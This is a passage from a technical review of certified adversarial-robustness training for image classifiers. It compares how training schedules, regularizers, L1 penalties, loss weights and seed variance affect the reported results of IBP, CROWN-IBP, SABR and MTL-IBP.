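| Wide-ResNet | CROWN-IBP | 28.18 | 29.93 | +1.75 | +2.37 |
| Wide-ResNet | Improved IBP | 31.29 | 34.09 | +2.80 | +4.79 |
| ResNeXt | Plain IBP | 28.81 | 31.72 | +2.91 | +4.87 |
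| ResNeXt | CROWN-IBP | 27.50 | 28.74 | +1.24 | +3.67 |
| ResNeXt | Improved IBP | 29.38 | 33.09 | +3.71 | +5.65 |

These gains are large compared with the seed standard deviations, which were all below 0.6 points, and they are larger than most of the gaps between methods at this radius. Clean accuracy rose even more than certified accuracy in all nine pairs, so the shorter runs had stopped too early for both measures.

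The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. On CNN-7, improved IBP leads plain IBP by 1.1 points after 70 epochs and by 1.4 after 160. On ResNeXt the lead grows from 0.6 to 1.4 points, so the short schedule shows less than half the benefit of the long one.

The benefit of longer training also depends on the network. In the CNN-7 ablation experiments, plain IBP without any batch normalization gained only 0.75 points from the extra 90 epochs, about a quarter of its gain with full batch normalization. An epoch count that looks sufficient for one network may therefore be too low for another.

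Of the 90 extra epochs, 60 went to the ramp, 10 to training at the full radius with the initial learning rate, and 20 to training after the learning rate had dropped. The experiment can't separate the effects of these three changes. On TinyImageNet, doubling the ramp while keeping the total number of epochs fixed barely changed the results for either version of IBP. This hints that the total matters more than the ramp, though both ramps were short and the radius was much smaller. A run with a 1+20+139 schedule would show how much of the gain remains without the longer ramp.

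### A ranking that reversed

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN-IBP led IBP by 1.5 points (33.06% against 31.56%) after 3,200 epochs of training, but trailed it by 2.7 points (30.33% against 32.99%) in the 160-epoch runs. Taken at face value, these results mean that CROWN-IBP is the better method only for people with a lot of computing time.

At least three other things changed along with the epochs.

Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal's group that IBP's 2018 figure of 31.56% required an extra adversarial loss, computed with PGD. IBP reached 26.48% without that loss, and Zhang's group argues that this is the right figure to compare with theirs. CROWN-IBP's lead in the long runs would then be 6.6 points, which makes the reversal look larger.

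The 33.06% also came from CROWN-IBP with a separate bound for each class, whereas the 160-epoch runs used loss fusion to save time. Shi and colleagues also tried CROWN-IBP with and without loss fusion at 160 epochs, before and after adding full batch normalization. The table compares their certified accuracies (%) with those of the earlier long runs.

| CROWN-IBP version | 160 epochs, before | 160 epochs, after | Earlier long run |
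|---|---|---|---|
| One bound per class | 31.98 | 33.07 | 33.06 (3,200 epochs) |
| Loss fusion | 23.89 | 31.2 | 33.38 (2,000 epochs) |

With one bound per class, 160 epochs were enough to match the 3,200-epoch result, and CROWN-IBP tied with plain IBP. With loss fusion, the short runs fell well behind the long one. Shi's group says as much: the fused version tends to need more epochs. (The 31.2% is almost a point above the five-run average of 30.33%, so the 160-epoch figures in this table may well come from single runs.)

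The third change, batch normalization, added 2.4 points to plain IBP at 160 epochs but only 1.1 to CROWN-IBP with one bound per class, so adding it everywhere favoured IBP.

I would therefore not attribute the reversal to the number of epochs alone. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that CROWN-IBP with loss fusion does badly on short schedules. Later results fit this. With loss fusion and 240 epochs, Mao and colleagues still found CROWN-IBP 2.5 points behind IBP on average. Kaulen and colleagues did not use loss fusion on CIFAR-10, and the best certified accuracies they list for the two methods after 260 epochs are less than a point apart, at 34.41% and 35.35%.

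The same effect appears, less strongly, on MNIST at radius 0.4. Published results put CROWN-IBP three points ahead of IBP, at 87.94% against 84.99%, but they used the unequal schedules described earlier, with 200 epochs for CROWN-IBP and 100 for IBP. When Shi and colleagues gave both methods 70 epochs and full batch normalization, they averaged 87.96% and 87.97%.

### Cutting an 800-epoch method to 160

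Shortening another method's training schedule can also determine which method scores higher. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one behind CROWN-IBP, built a network in which each neuron outputs the L-infinity distance between its inputs and its weights instead of a weighted sum. After 800 epochs, it reached 35.10% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, slightly above the best 160-epoch run of improved IBP.

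Shi and colleagues then trained the same kind of network for 160 epochs, shortening every part of its schedule in proportion. The network reached 31.56%, which was 3.5 points lower than before and almost three points below the average for improved IBP.

This shows that the distance network needs more than a fifth of its original schedule, at least when every phase is cut proportionally. It is weaker evidence about which method is better at 160 epochs. Training the network involves ramping up p as well as the radius, starting with a smoother p-norm distance and gradually raising p to the L-infinity case. The proportional cut shortens both ramps by the same factor, and another division of the 160 epochs might have worked better. Improved IBP, however, used a schedule that its inventors had chosen for it. A fairer test would tune both methods at 160 epochs and again at 800.

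### Moving the learning-rate cuts

A longer run needs later learning-rate cuts. Mao and colleagues use the same initial rate and the same two cuts to a fifth as Shi and colleagues. In the two groups' CIFAR-10 schedules, the cuts come at these epochs:

| Total epochs | End of ramp | First cut | Second cut | Equivalent epochs at the initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 21 | 50 | 60 | 52.4 |
| 160 | 81 | 120 | 140 | 124.8 |
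| 240 | 121 | 200 | 220 | 204.8 |

In the last column, an epoch after the first learning-rate cut counts as a fifth of an epoch, and an epoch after the second counts as a twenty-fifth. For the 70-epoch run, the total is 50 + 10/5 + 10/25 = 52.4. This total is a crude measure of how far the weights can move, because Adam, the optimizer in these runs, changes each weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate.

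Extending the 70-epoch run to 1+80+79 without moving the learning-rate cuts from epochs 50 and 60 more than doubles its length, but the new run is equivalent to only 50 + 10/5 + 100/25 = 56 epochs at the initial rate, hardly more than before. Both cuts also now fall inside the ramp. By epoch 60 the learning rate is a twenty-fifth of its initial value while about a third of the increase in radius is still to come, so the network must adapt to the largest perturbations with the smallest updates. The result would look like evidence that longer training doesn't help.

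The opposite mistake is to shorten a 160-epoch run to 70 and leave the cuts at 120 and 140, where they never happen.

The published schedules don't quite scale the cuts in proportion to the total number of epochs, though doing so is a reasonable start. When the total rises from 160 to 240 epochs, the ramp and the stretch between the ramp and the first cut each gain 40 epochs, while the part after the first cut stays at 40. Kaulen and colleagues instead count from the end of the ramp. Their search places the first cut anywhere from zero epochs to half the total after the ramp ends, and the second up to a quarter of the total after the first. A cut therefore can't land inside the ramp, whatever the total, but it can fall beyond the end of the run, in which case the program ignores it.

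### When more epochs stop helping

Overfitting limits how many epochs are useful, because the network keeps improving on the training images while its accuracy on new ones stalls or falls. Mao and colleagues found strong overfitting in many networks they trained with published settings. To reduce it, they used an L1 penalty, which discourages large weights, and increased it until accuracy on the training and evaluation images roughly matched.

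The chosen L1 penalties suggest where longer training is safest. On CIFAR-10, all six certified methods did best with no L1 penalty at 8/255, while all six used one at 2/255. Training against large perturbations already restricts the weights heavily, which probably leaves less room to overfit. This would fit with the total number of epochs rising for 8/255 and staying at 160 for 2/255. TinyImageNet fits less well, because its total also rose, doubling to 160, but the methods needed some of the largest penalties there.

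One could also stop training when certified accuracy on held-out images peaks, or keep the copy of the network from that point. This is easy with IBP, because the bounds computed during training give a good estimate of the final certified accuracy. But IBP bounds certified almost nothing on the MTL-IBP network for 2/255, so they could not be used to decide when to stop. For methods like this, Mao and colleagues used stochastic weight averaging, which averages weights from several points in training and so depends less on the exact stopping point.

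### Equal epochs, unequal training

An epoch is one pass through the training images, so the number of weight updates it contains depends on the batch size. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which gives 391 updates per epoch at the usual batch size of 128. Kaulen and colleagues used batches of 512 to make better use of their GPUs, which gives 98. Their 260 epochs therefore contain about 25,500 updates, compared with 93,800 in Mao's 240 epochs and 27,400 in Shi's short schedule of 70. Although Kaulen's schedule is one of the longest recent ones in epochs, it has fewer updates than Shi's, which stopped too early.

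Still, the networks trained by Kaulen's group don't look undertrained. One of their IBP configurations reached 35.35% certified and 50.98% clean accuracy, against 35.28% and 48.51% in Mao's benchmark. The group had noticed in preliminary experiments that larger batches hurt certified training. But it also tuned the learning rate, the optimizer and much else, which seems to have made up for having fewer updates. Training for 260 epochs therefore reproduces their schedule only if the batch size and learning rate are also the same.

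Computing time differs even more. Let T be the cost of an ordinary training step on one batch. Mao and colleagues put IBP at 2T and CROWN-IBP with loss fusion at 4T. SABR and MTL-IBP cost (M + 2)T, where M is the number of attack steps, counting restarts. TAPS runs a separate attack for each of the K classes, though only through the second part of the network, and costs

2t + K(M + 1)(T − t),

where t is the ordinary cost of the first part. STAPS adds another (M + 1)T for the attack that places its small box.

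The table below lists the training times they measured on CIFAR-10, in hours. The runs at the two radii used different GPUs, so the times are comparable only within a column.

| Method | 8/255, 240 epochs (hours) | Relative to IBP | 2/255, 160 epochs (hours) | Relative to IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 3.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 5.8 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| SABR | 11.4 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
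| TAPS | 9.2 | 3.0 | 30.6 | 9.2 |
| STAPS | 27.5 | 9.0 | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| MTL-IBP | 6.1 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

Training time depends as much on the settings as on the method. TAPS took three times as long as IBP at 8/255 but nine times as long at 2/255, mainly because the part of the network under attack had one ReLU layer at 8/255 and five at 2/255. The formulas also give only rough estimates. By the formulas, SABR with ten attack steps and three restarts should have taken 16 times as long as IBP at 8/255, but it took 3.7 times as long.

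CROWN-IBP's training time also depends on how the epochs are divided among the warm-up, ramp and final phase. In Shi and colleagues' runs on CNN-7, an epoch took 30 seconds during the warm-up and 54.8 in the final phase for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. During the ramp, an epoch took 54.8 seconds with IBP and 78.5 with CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP therefore needed 22% more time over the 160-epoch schedule, enough to run IBP for about 194 epochs. Dropping loss fusion slows CROWN-IBP further. In Kaulen and colleagues' searches at 8/255, which used the same number of trials for each method, CROWN-IBP took 457 hours and IBP took 159.

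A benchmark that trains every method for 240 epochs thus gives STAPS as much computing time as IBP would use in about 2,160 epochs. This is unfair to IBP if the extra time would improve its results. The small difference between IBP's results at 160 and 240 epochs suggests that more epochs would help little on CNN-7, but a researcher with a fixed number of GPU-hours could also use them for a wider network, more seeds or a better search for settings.

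## Setting the regularization strength and the loss weights

"Regularization" can mean several things in a certified training paper. The regularizers of Shi and colleagues act only until the ramp ends, while an L1 penalty acts throughout training. The IBP loss also restricts the weights, and how strongly it does so depends on alpha in MTL-IBP, the box ratio in SABR and the training radius. A paper that reports a single "regularization weight" does not specify most of these settings.

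### The two ramp regularizers

One of the two ramp regularizers penalizes wide intervals. Let D₀ be the average interval width at the input, Dᵢ the average width at hidden layer i before the ReLU, and m the number of hidden layers. The tightness term is

L_tight = (2/m) · Σ ReLU(1/2 − D₀/Dᵢ),

summed over the hidden layers. A layer adds nothing until its intervals are more than twice as wide as those at the input. If they are eight times as wide, the layer adds 2 · (1/2 − 1/8) = 0.75, divided by m. The 1/2 is a tolerance that Shi and colleagues kept fixed in all their experiments.

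The other regularizer balances active and inactive neurons, using the centre of each neuron's interval. In layer i, let pᵢ be the sum of the active neurons' centres divided by the sum of the inactive neurons' centres, ignoring the minus sign. Let qᵢ be the corresponding ratio for the two groups' contributions to the variance of the centres. The balance term is

L_relu = (2/m) · Σ [ReLU(1/2 − min(pᵢ, 1/pᵢ)) + ReLU(1/2 − min(qᵢ, 1/qᵢ))].

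The term is zero as long as every ratio stays between 1/2 and 2. It balances the contributions of the two groups rather than their sizes, so it allows many inactive neurons. In networks trained with the full method, about 76% of the neurons were still inactive.

The training loss is then

certified loss + λ · (L_tight + L_relu), with λ = λ₀ · (1 − ε/ε_target),

where ε is the current training radius and ε_target the radius at the end of the ramp. L_tight can't exceed 1 and L_relu can't exceed 2, so with lambda-zero at 0.5 the two add at most 1.5 to the loss. For comparison, a ten-class network that scores every class equally has a clean loss of ln 10, about 2.3. The weight λ has halved by the time the radius reaches half its target, and it is zero in the final phase. For CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, the regularizers make a ramp epoch 17% slower and the whole 160-epoch run 9% slower.

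Shi and colleagues also tested each regularizer alone at 8/255 on networks that already had full batch normalization and IBP initialization. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Regularizers | Certified, 70 epochs | Certified, 160 epochs | Clean, 70 epochs | Clean, 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.40 ± 0.35 | 32.37 ± 0.34 | 41.07 | 45.41 |
| Tightness only | 31.04 ± 0.49 | 33.26 ± 0.20 | 43.24 | 46.92 |
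| Balance only | 30.62 ± 0.23 | 33.54 ± 0.44 | 41.51 | 46.71 |
| Both | 31.19 ± 0.24 | 34.42 ± 0.32 | 43.36 | 48.28 |

Together, the regularizers add 0.8 points of certified accuracy on the short schedule (70 epochs) and 2.05 on the long one (160 epochs). Most of the difference comes from the balance term, which on its own adds 0.2 points on the short schedule, less than the seed standard deviation, and 1.2 on the long one. Someone who tested it only on the short schedule would probably have dropped it. The regularizers may help more on the long schedule because they have 80 ramp epochs to act in instead of 20. But the final phase is also longer, so the experiment can't show whether the longer ramp is the cause.

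The benefit also depends on batch normalization and the training method. Shi and colleagues warn that without batch normalization, a network can lower the tightness penalty simply by shrinking its outputs. They also found that adding IBP initialization or the regularizers to CROWN-IBP did not significantly change its results.

### How much lambda-zero matters

Shi and colleagues tried five values of lambda-zero on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the 160-epoch schedule and five runs per value.

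| Lambda-zero | Verified error (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66.44 | 33.56 ± 0.24 | 46.97 ± 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 66.54 | 33.46 ± 0.48 | 46.92 ± 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 65.58 | 34.42 ± 0.32 | 48.28 ± 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 65.42 | 34.58 ± 0.22 | 49.02 ± 0.33 |
| 2.0 | 66.91 | 33.09 ± 0.26 | 46.20 ± 0.37 |

They conclude that the method is not very sensitive to lambda-zero. That is reasonable for certified accuracy between 0.5 and 1, where the two results differ by less than the seed standard deviations, although clean accuracy is 0.7 points higher at 1 than at 0.5. But doubling lambda-zero from 1 to 2 lowers certified accuracy by 1.5 points, and reducing it from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers it by about one point. Even the worst value in the table still does better than no regularizers.

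Those effects are large compared with the differences between methods at this radius. In the three-seed averages of Mao and colleagues, all methods except CROWN-IBP are within 0.43 points of each other. If the newer methods respond to lambda-zero as IBP does, a poor choice for one of them could move it from first to last among these five.

Shi and colleagues report using a regularization strength of 0.5 for all their main MNIST and CIFAR-10 results and 0.1 for TinyImageNet, without tuning it for each network or schedule. This shows that a default can work well, but not that other values would have worked equally well.

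A shared default may also suit some methods better than others. Mao and colleagues' benchmark used a lambda-zero of 0.5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on TinyImageNet for every certified method. Kaulen and colleagues instead tuned it for each method, searching between 0 and 1. Their listed configurations for CROWN-IBP use at most 0.19 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and at most 0.30 on TinyImageNet, but between 0.22 and 0.61 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This makes sense because their CROWN-IBP shifts almost entirely to IBP bounds only at 8/255, and the regularizers were designed to help those bounds. However, the search changed many settings at once, so it provides only weak evidence for any one value.

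### The L1 penalty

An L1 penalty adds

w · Σ|W|

to the loss, where the sum runs over the weights of the convolutional and linear layers and w is the strength. People use L1 penalties in ordinary training too, but the penalty has a special connection to IBP. If all the intervals entering a neuron have half-width r, the outgoing half-width is r times the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights. Shrinking that sum therefore narrows the interval directly, although batch normalization can undo some of this by rescaling.

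Mao and colleagues used an L1 penalty, as earlier groups had, and tuned its strength for each method and test to reduce the overfitting described above. They searched six values from 1 to 50 millionths. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they also tried 3 millionths, the value De Palma's group had used there. The table gives the strengths they chose, in millionths.

| Test | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | TAPS | STAPS | MTL-IBP |
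|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

For IBP, they also published the certified accuracy at each strength. Each value comes from a single run, so the last column adds the standard deviation across seeds from their separate three-seed runs. All accuracies are percentages.

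| Test | w = 0 | 1 millionth | 2 millionths | 5 millionths | 10 millionths | Seed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 98.21 | 98.22 | 98.26 | 98.13 | – | 0.03 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 93.56 | 93.82 | 93.66 | 93.76 | – | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 55.45 | 55.99 | 55.01 | 54.11 | – | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 35.28 | 34.36 | – | – | – | 0.28 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 19.04 | – | 19.82 | 19.80 | 19.82 | 0.19 |

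On TinyImageNet, the L1 penalty adds about 0.8 points, and any strength from 2 to 10 millionths works equally well. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even the weakest penalty lowers the score by 0.9 points. At 2/255, the half-point gain from the weakest penalty is smaller than the seed standard deviation, so IBP may not need a penalty there. But too strong a penalty does seem to hurt. IBP scores 1.9 points lower with the strength chosen for STAPS, 5 millionths, than with its own. Copying one method's L1 strength to another can therefore create a larger difference than most of those reported in papers.

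Kaulen and colleagues searched a wider range of regularization strengths, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, and found much the same pattern. At 8/255, all their listed configurations use less than 7 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the weakest penalty that Mao's group tried. On TinyImageNet, SABR and MTL-IBP use 6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The two groups differ most on MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, where Kaulen's group chose about 7 × 10⁻⁶ and Mao's chose 5 × 10⁻⁵.

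### How the IBP loss restricts the weights

Like the L1 penalty, the IBP loss restricts the weights. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) worked out the form of this restriction in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*.

The function y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2), with both inputs in [−1, 1], simplifies to 2 · x1, so y lies in [−2, 2]. IBP gives each bracket the interval [−2, 2] and their sum [−4, 4]. Propagation tightness is the width of the best possible interval divided by the width of the IBP interval, here 4/8 = 0.5. IBP loses precision because x2 reaches the output along two paths with opposite signs, and IBP adds the sizes of the two effects when they should cancel.

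For a network of two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the half-widths at radius ε are

- best possible interval: |W₂W₁|ε
- IBP interval: |W₂||W₁|ε

where ε stands for a vector with the radius in every entry. The two agree only if, for each pair of input and output, every path between them has the same sign or contributes nothing. This is a severe demand. In such a network with ten inputs and ten outputs, the combined matrix W₂W₁ has 100 entries, but training could choose only 19 of their signs freely. In general it is 2d − 1 signs out of d². A network with so little freedom fits the data less well, which helps explain why IBP training lowers clean accuracy.

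In a ReLU network, tightness varies from image to image. Mao and Müller's group measured it for perturbations too small to switch any neuron on or off, so the network is linear around each image. They found that IBP training raises tightness almost to 1, while training without IBP barely raises it. Methods such as SABR raise it less than IBP training does, by an amount that depends on the size of the propagated box and the weight on the IBP loss, but they perform better. High tightness makes a network easy to certify with IBP, but robust networks don't generally need high tightness.

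In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues compared tightness with certified accuracy across methods. At the smaller radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, networks with lower tightness always had higher certified accuracy, and the best had a tightness close to zero. At the larger radii, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the relationship was unclear. Tightness was much higher overall, and networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy.

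Each network in this comparison was trained with a different method, so the networks differed in more than tightness. The pattern at small radii therefore doesn't prove that loosening the restriction would improve any given method. Changing the strength of the IBP loss within one method is a better test.

### Alpha and the SABR box ratio

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) treats alpha and the SABR box ratio as two versions of the same control. As either setting increases from 0 to 1, the loss rises continuously from the adversarial loss to the full IBP loss.

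MTL-IBP weights the adversarial loss by 1 − α and the IBP loss by α. Even a small α can have a large effect, because the IBP loss is often much larger than the adversarial loss. If the adversarial loss is 1 and the IBP loss is 50, an α of 0.01 gives a total of 0.99 + 0.50 = 1.49, about a third of which comes from the IBP loss.

SABR instead uses a smaller box. With box ratio s and training radius ε, it moves the point found by the attack to within (1 − s)ε of the original image, then propagates a box of radius sε around it, so the small box always fits inside the full one. With s = 0.7 and ε = 8/255, the centre can be up to 2.4/255 from the original in each colour value, and the box extends 5.6/255 from the centre in either direction.

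If alpha is too low, even a thorough verifier can't certify the network, while too high a value makes the network easy to certify but lowers its clean accuracy. The best value therefore depends on the verifier, and De Palma and colleagues expect less precise verifiers to need a larger alpha. They also found that the alpha whose loss is closest to the true worst-case loss doesn't necessarily perform best, so alpha has to be tuned on the results.

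Mao and colleagues varied the box ratio for SABR and STAPS and alpha for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Weakening the IBP loss at first improved both clean and certified accuracy. Weakening it further kept raising clean accuracy but sharply reduced certified accuracy. Setting alpha too high at this radius can therefore make a method look worse on both measures.

The values that the two large searches selected differ greatly.

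| Test | Alpha, Mao and colleagues | Alpha, Kaulen and colleagues | SABR ratio, Mao and colleagues | SABR ratio, Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 0.02 | – | 0.4 | – |
| MNIST 0.3 | 0.5 | – | 0.8 | – |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.001–0.002 | 0.1 | 0.012–0.029 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.216–0.5 | 0.7 | 0.305–0.5 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.001–0.002 |

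Both groups found that large radii need a much stronger IBP loss than small ones. But at the small radii, Kaulen and colleagues gave that loss a far lower weight than the other group did. On TinyImageNet, they attribute MTL-IBP's rise in certified accuracy from 27.73% to 30.67% mainly to a smaller alpha and larger radii.

Even these values may not be the best. Kaulen's group searched from 0.001 to 0.5 for both settings, and several of the selected values lie at the ends of that range. The ratio of 0.7 that Mao's group chose for SABR at 8/255 is above that range. Mao's group tried no alpha below 0.01, the value it selected at 2/255.

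Other settings also change the strength of the IBP loss, so equal alphas or box ratios don't guarantee equal strength. In SABR and STAPS at 2/255, Mao and colleagues multiplied the interval's width after each ReLU by 0.8. CNN-7 has six ReLU layers, and 0.8⁶ is about 0.26, so this alone can reduce the final widths to roughly a quarter. For MTL-IBP at the same radius, they ran the attack over twice the radius, which increases the adversarial loss and its share of the total.

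### A sweep over 20 values of alpha

Kaulen and colleagues tested the effect of changing alpha alone. They trained MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 with 20 values of alpha from one millionth to 1, each roughly double the one before, and kept all other settings as De Palma's group had published them. They compared the resulting trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy with those from their full search, which tuned more than a dozen settings together.

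The full search matched the sweep at 8/255 and in places beat it at 2/255, even though it started without any known settings. Still, at 8/255, changing alpha in a well-tuned configuration was enough to get a competitive set of trade-offs. Authors who can't run a full search could at least publish such a sweep.

The result at 2/255 is harder to interpret because the group certified the sweep's networks only with CROWN, a fairly fast verifier based on linear bounds. For the MTL-IBP networks from the full search, they compared the rankings under CROWN and a thorough verifier. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.98 across 12 networks at 8/255 but only 0.33 across 10 networks at 2/255. The best alpha in the sweep at 2/255 may therefore not be the best under a thorough verifier.

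### Clean loss and a larger training radius

Many runs also mix in some clean loss, either with the falling kappa described earlier or with a constant weight. Mao and colleagues tried constant weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and were surprised that a nonzero weight could greatly improve both clean and certified accuracy at small radii. On CIFAR-10, they chose 0.3 for SABR and 0.1 for MTL-IBP at 2/255, but 0 for every method at 8/255. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, they chose 0 in every test. They first had to fix a fault in earlier code that changed the batch normalization statistics between computing the clean loss and the robust loss.

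Training at a radius above the test radius has the opposite effect, since it widens the intervals and restricts the weights more, so the two settings can offset each other. The IBP configuration with the highest certified accuracy that Kaulen and colleagues list for 8/255 ends with a clean-loss weight of about 0.46 but trains at 1.47 times the test radius. It matches the certified accuracy of Mao's IBP network, which used no clean loss and trained at the test radius, and has higher clean accuracy. A search that varied only one of the two settings might well have missed this combination.

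Researchers first enlarged the training radius for other reasons. To reduce overfitting on MNIST, Shi's group followed Zhang's group and trained at a radius of 0.2 when testing at 0.1, and at 0.4 when testing at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, earlier groups had trained at 1.1 times the test radius, but Shi's group found this made little difference and dropped it.

Training on MNIST with a radius larger than 0.3 may do more harm than good when certifying at 0.3. Mao and colleagues certified 93.18% of the images when they ran IBP in their own code with Shi's settings, which include the larger radius. They certified 93.56% when they trained at 0.3 without an L1 penalty. The published settings otherwise look the same, so the smaller radius probably accounts for the gain, which is almost four times the seed standard deviation. Adding a weak L1 penalty raised the result to 93.82%, so the penalty seems to work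 better against overfitting here than the larger radius does.

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Mao's group tried training radii of 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times the test radius. SABR and STAPS did best at 1.5, and the other methods at 1. SABR and STAPS propagate only a small part of the box, so they can probably use a larger box without restricting the weights too much. For example, with a ratio of 0.1 and a training radius of 3/255, SABR's small box has a radius of 0.3/255.

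Kaulen and colleagues report that for IBP, a larger training radius gives higher certified accuracy at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet. The configurations they list are consistent with this at 8/255 but not on TinyImageNet, where certified accuracy was 21.60% and 21.82% at 1.00 and 1.03 times the test radius, but 20.79% at 1.40 times. The run with the larger radius also put more weight on the clean loss, which may hide the effect.

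Two of their SABR configurations at 8/255 show how little a reader can infer from one setting. One has a ratio of 0.336 and trains at 1.48 times the test radius, while the other has a ratio of 0.5 and trains at the test radius. Both should therefore propagate boxes of radius 4/255, but the first certifies 31.55% of the images and the second 34.96%. The two configurations also differ in attack radius and number of attack steps, and their ramps differ by 41 epochs.

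### Which settings mattered most in an automated search

Kaulen and colleagues applied functional analysis of variance (fANOVA) to their search results to find out which settings mattered most. The method fits a model that predicts accuracy from the settings. For each setting, it averages the predictions over all values of the other settings and measures how much this average varies as the setting changes. The setting's importance score is this variation's share of the total variance in predicted accuracy.

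Suppose there are only two settings, alpha and the training radius, each either low or high. The model predicts these certified accuracies in per cent:

| | Low radius | High radius |
|---|---|---|
| Low alpha | 30 | 32 |
| High alpha | 34 | 36 |

The four predictions have a variance of 5. Averaging them over the radius gives 31 for low alpha and 35 for high alpha, and these two averages have a variance of 4. Alpha therefore has an importance of 4/5, or 80%, and the radius has the remaining 20%.

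The search covered 300 trials per method and test. These settings stood out:

| Method | Most influential settings |
|---|---|
| IBP | Starting and final kappa on every test; training radius on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and TinyImageNet |
| CROWN-IBP | Kappa on every test; final beta for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| SABR | Box ratio and training radius on every test; attack steps and attack radius |
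| MTL-IBP | Alpha on every test; training radius and attack radius on many |

Most of these settings control how strongly the IBP loss acts compared with the clean or adversarial loss. Earlier papers often reused standard values for several of them, including the training radius and the attack radius.

The scores depend on the range searched. Alpha could vary 500-fold, from nearly pure adversarial training to an even mix. Lambda-zero could vary only between 0 and 1, and in Shi's test, nonzero values in that range gave results about one point apart. Lambda-zero could therefore have a low score and still matter when two methods are half a point apart.

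A setting can also matter even when its own score is low. If the predictions in the example were 30 and 36 in the top row and 36 and 30 in the bottom row, the average would be 33 for each value of alpha and each value of the radius. Both settings would then score zero, although changing either one alone moves the result by six points. Kaulen's group stresses that such interactions are common in certified training.

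The certified accuracy scores also come from the fast verifiers used during the search. At small radii, these verifiers miss many images that a thorough verifier can certify, especially when the IBP loss is weak. The scores therefore probably overstate how much alpha and the SABR box ratio affect final certified accuracy at 2/255.

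## Measuring how much results vary between seeds

A half-point gain from a new lambda-zero or a longer ramp means little until one knows how far certified accuracy moves when only the seed changes. Measuring this is simple but expensive. Fix the code, the hardware, the data and every setting. Choose n seeds in advance, train one network with each, and verify all n networks with the same verifier and time limit. Then report the mean, the standard deviation and n. For certified accuracies x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, the seed standard deviation is

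s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)).

The divisor used in the standard deviation matters when the number of runs, n, is small. NumPy divides by n by default instead of n − 1, which makes the standard deviation of three runs 18% too low. Failed runs belong in the calculation, because someone who trains a single network may get one.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) lists every run of an experiment that changed only the seed. They trained small networks on MNIST with plain IBP and tested them at a radius of 0.3. The ten certified accuracies of a convolutional network were, from lowest to highest, 85.0, 85.4, 85.7, 86.1, 86.1, 86.2, 86.3, 86.5, 86.6 and 86.8%. The mean is 86.1% and the standard deviation is 0.56 points.

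### How little three runs can tell

Most published standard deviations come from only three runs, and the list above shows how unreliable that is. With the same network and settings, three runs from the list could give a standard deviation of 0.06 points (86.1, 86.1 and 86.2%) or 0.99 points (86.8, 86.6 and 85.0%).

If the results follow a normal distribution with true standard deviation σ, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This gives a 95% interval for σ:

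s · √((n − 1)/χ²_high) to s · √((n − 1)/χ²_low),

where χ²_low and χ²_high cut off 2.5% of the distribution at either end. For three runs they are 0.051 and 7.38, so the true deviation can plausibly be anything from half the measured one to six times as much.

| Runs | Interval for σ | Example: s = 0.30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52s to 6.28s | 0.16 to 1.89 |
| 5 | 0.60s to 2.87s | 0.18 to 0.86 |
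| 10 | 0.69s to 1.83s | 0.21 to 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.76s to 1.46s | 0.23 to 0.44 |

The largest improvement comes from the first two extra runs. Going from three to five cuts the upper limit by more than half.

Even these intervals may be too narrow, because training sometimes goes much worse than a normal distribution would suggest. Jovanović and colleagues also ran ten seeds on a fully connected network. Nine runs certified between 69.0% and 74.0% of the images, and the tenth certified 65.0%. That one run raises the standard deviation from 1.5 to 2.45 points. A random sample of three of the ten runs would exclude it 70% of the time.

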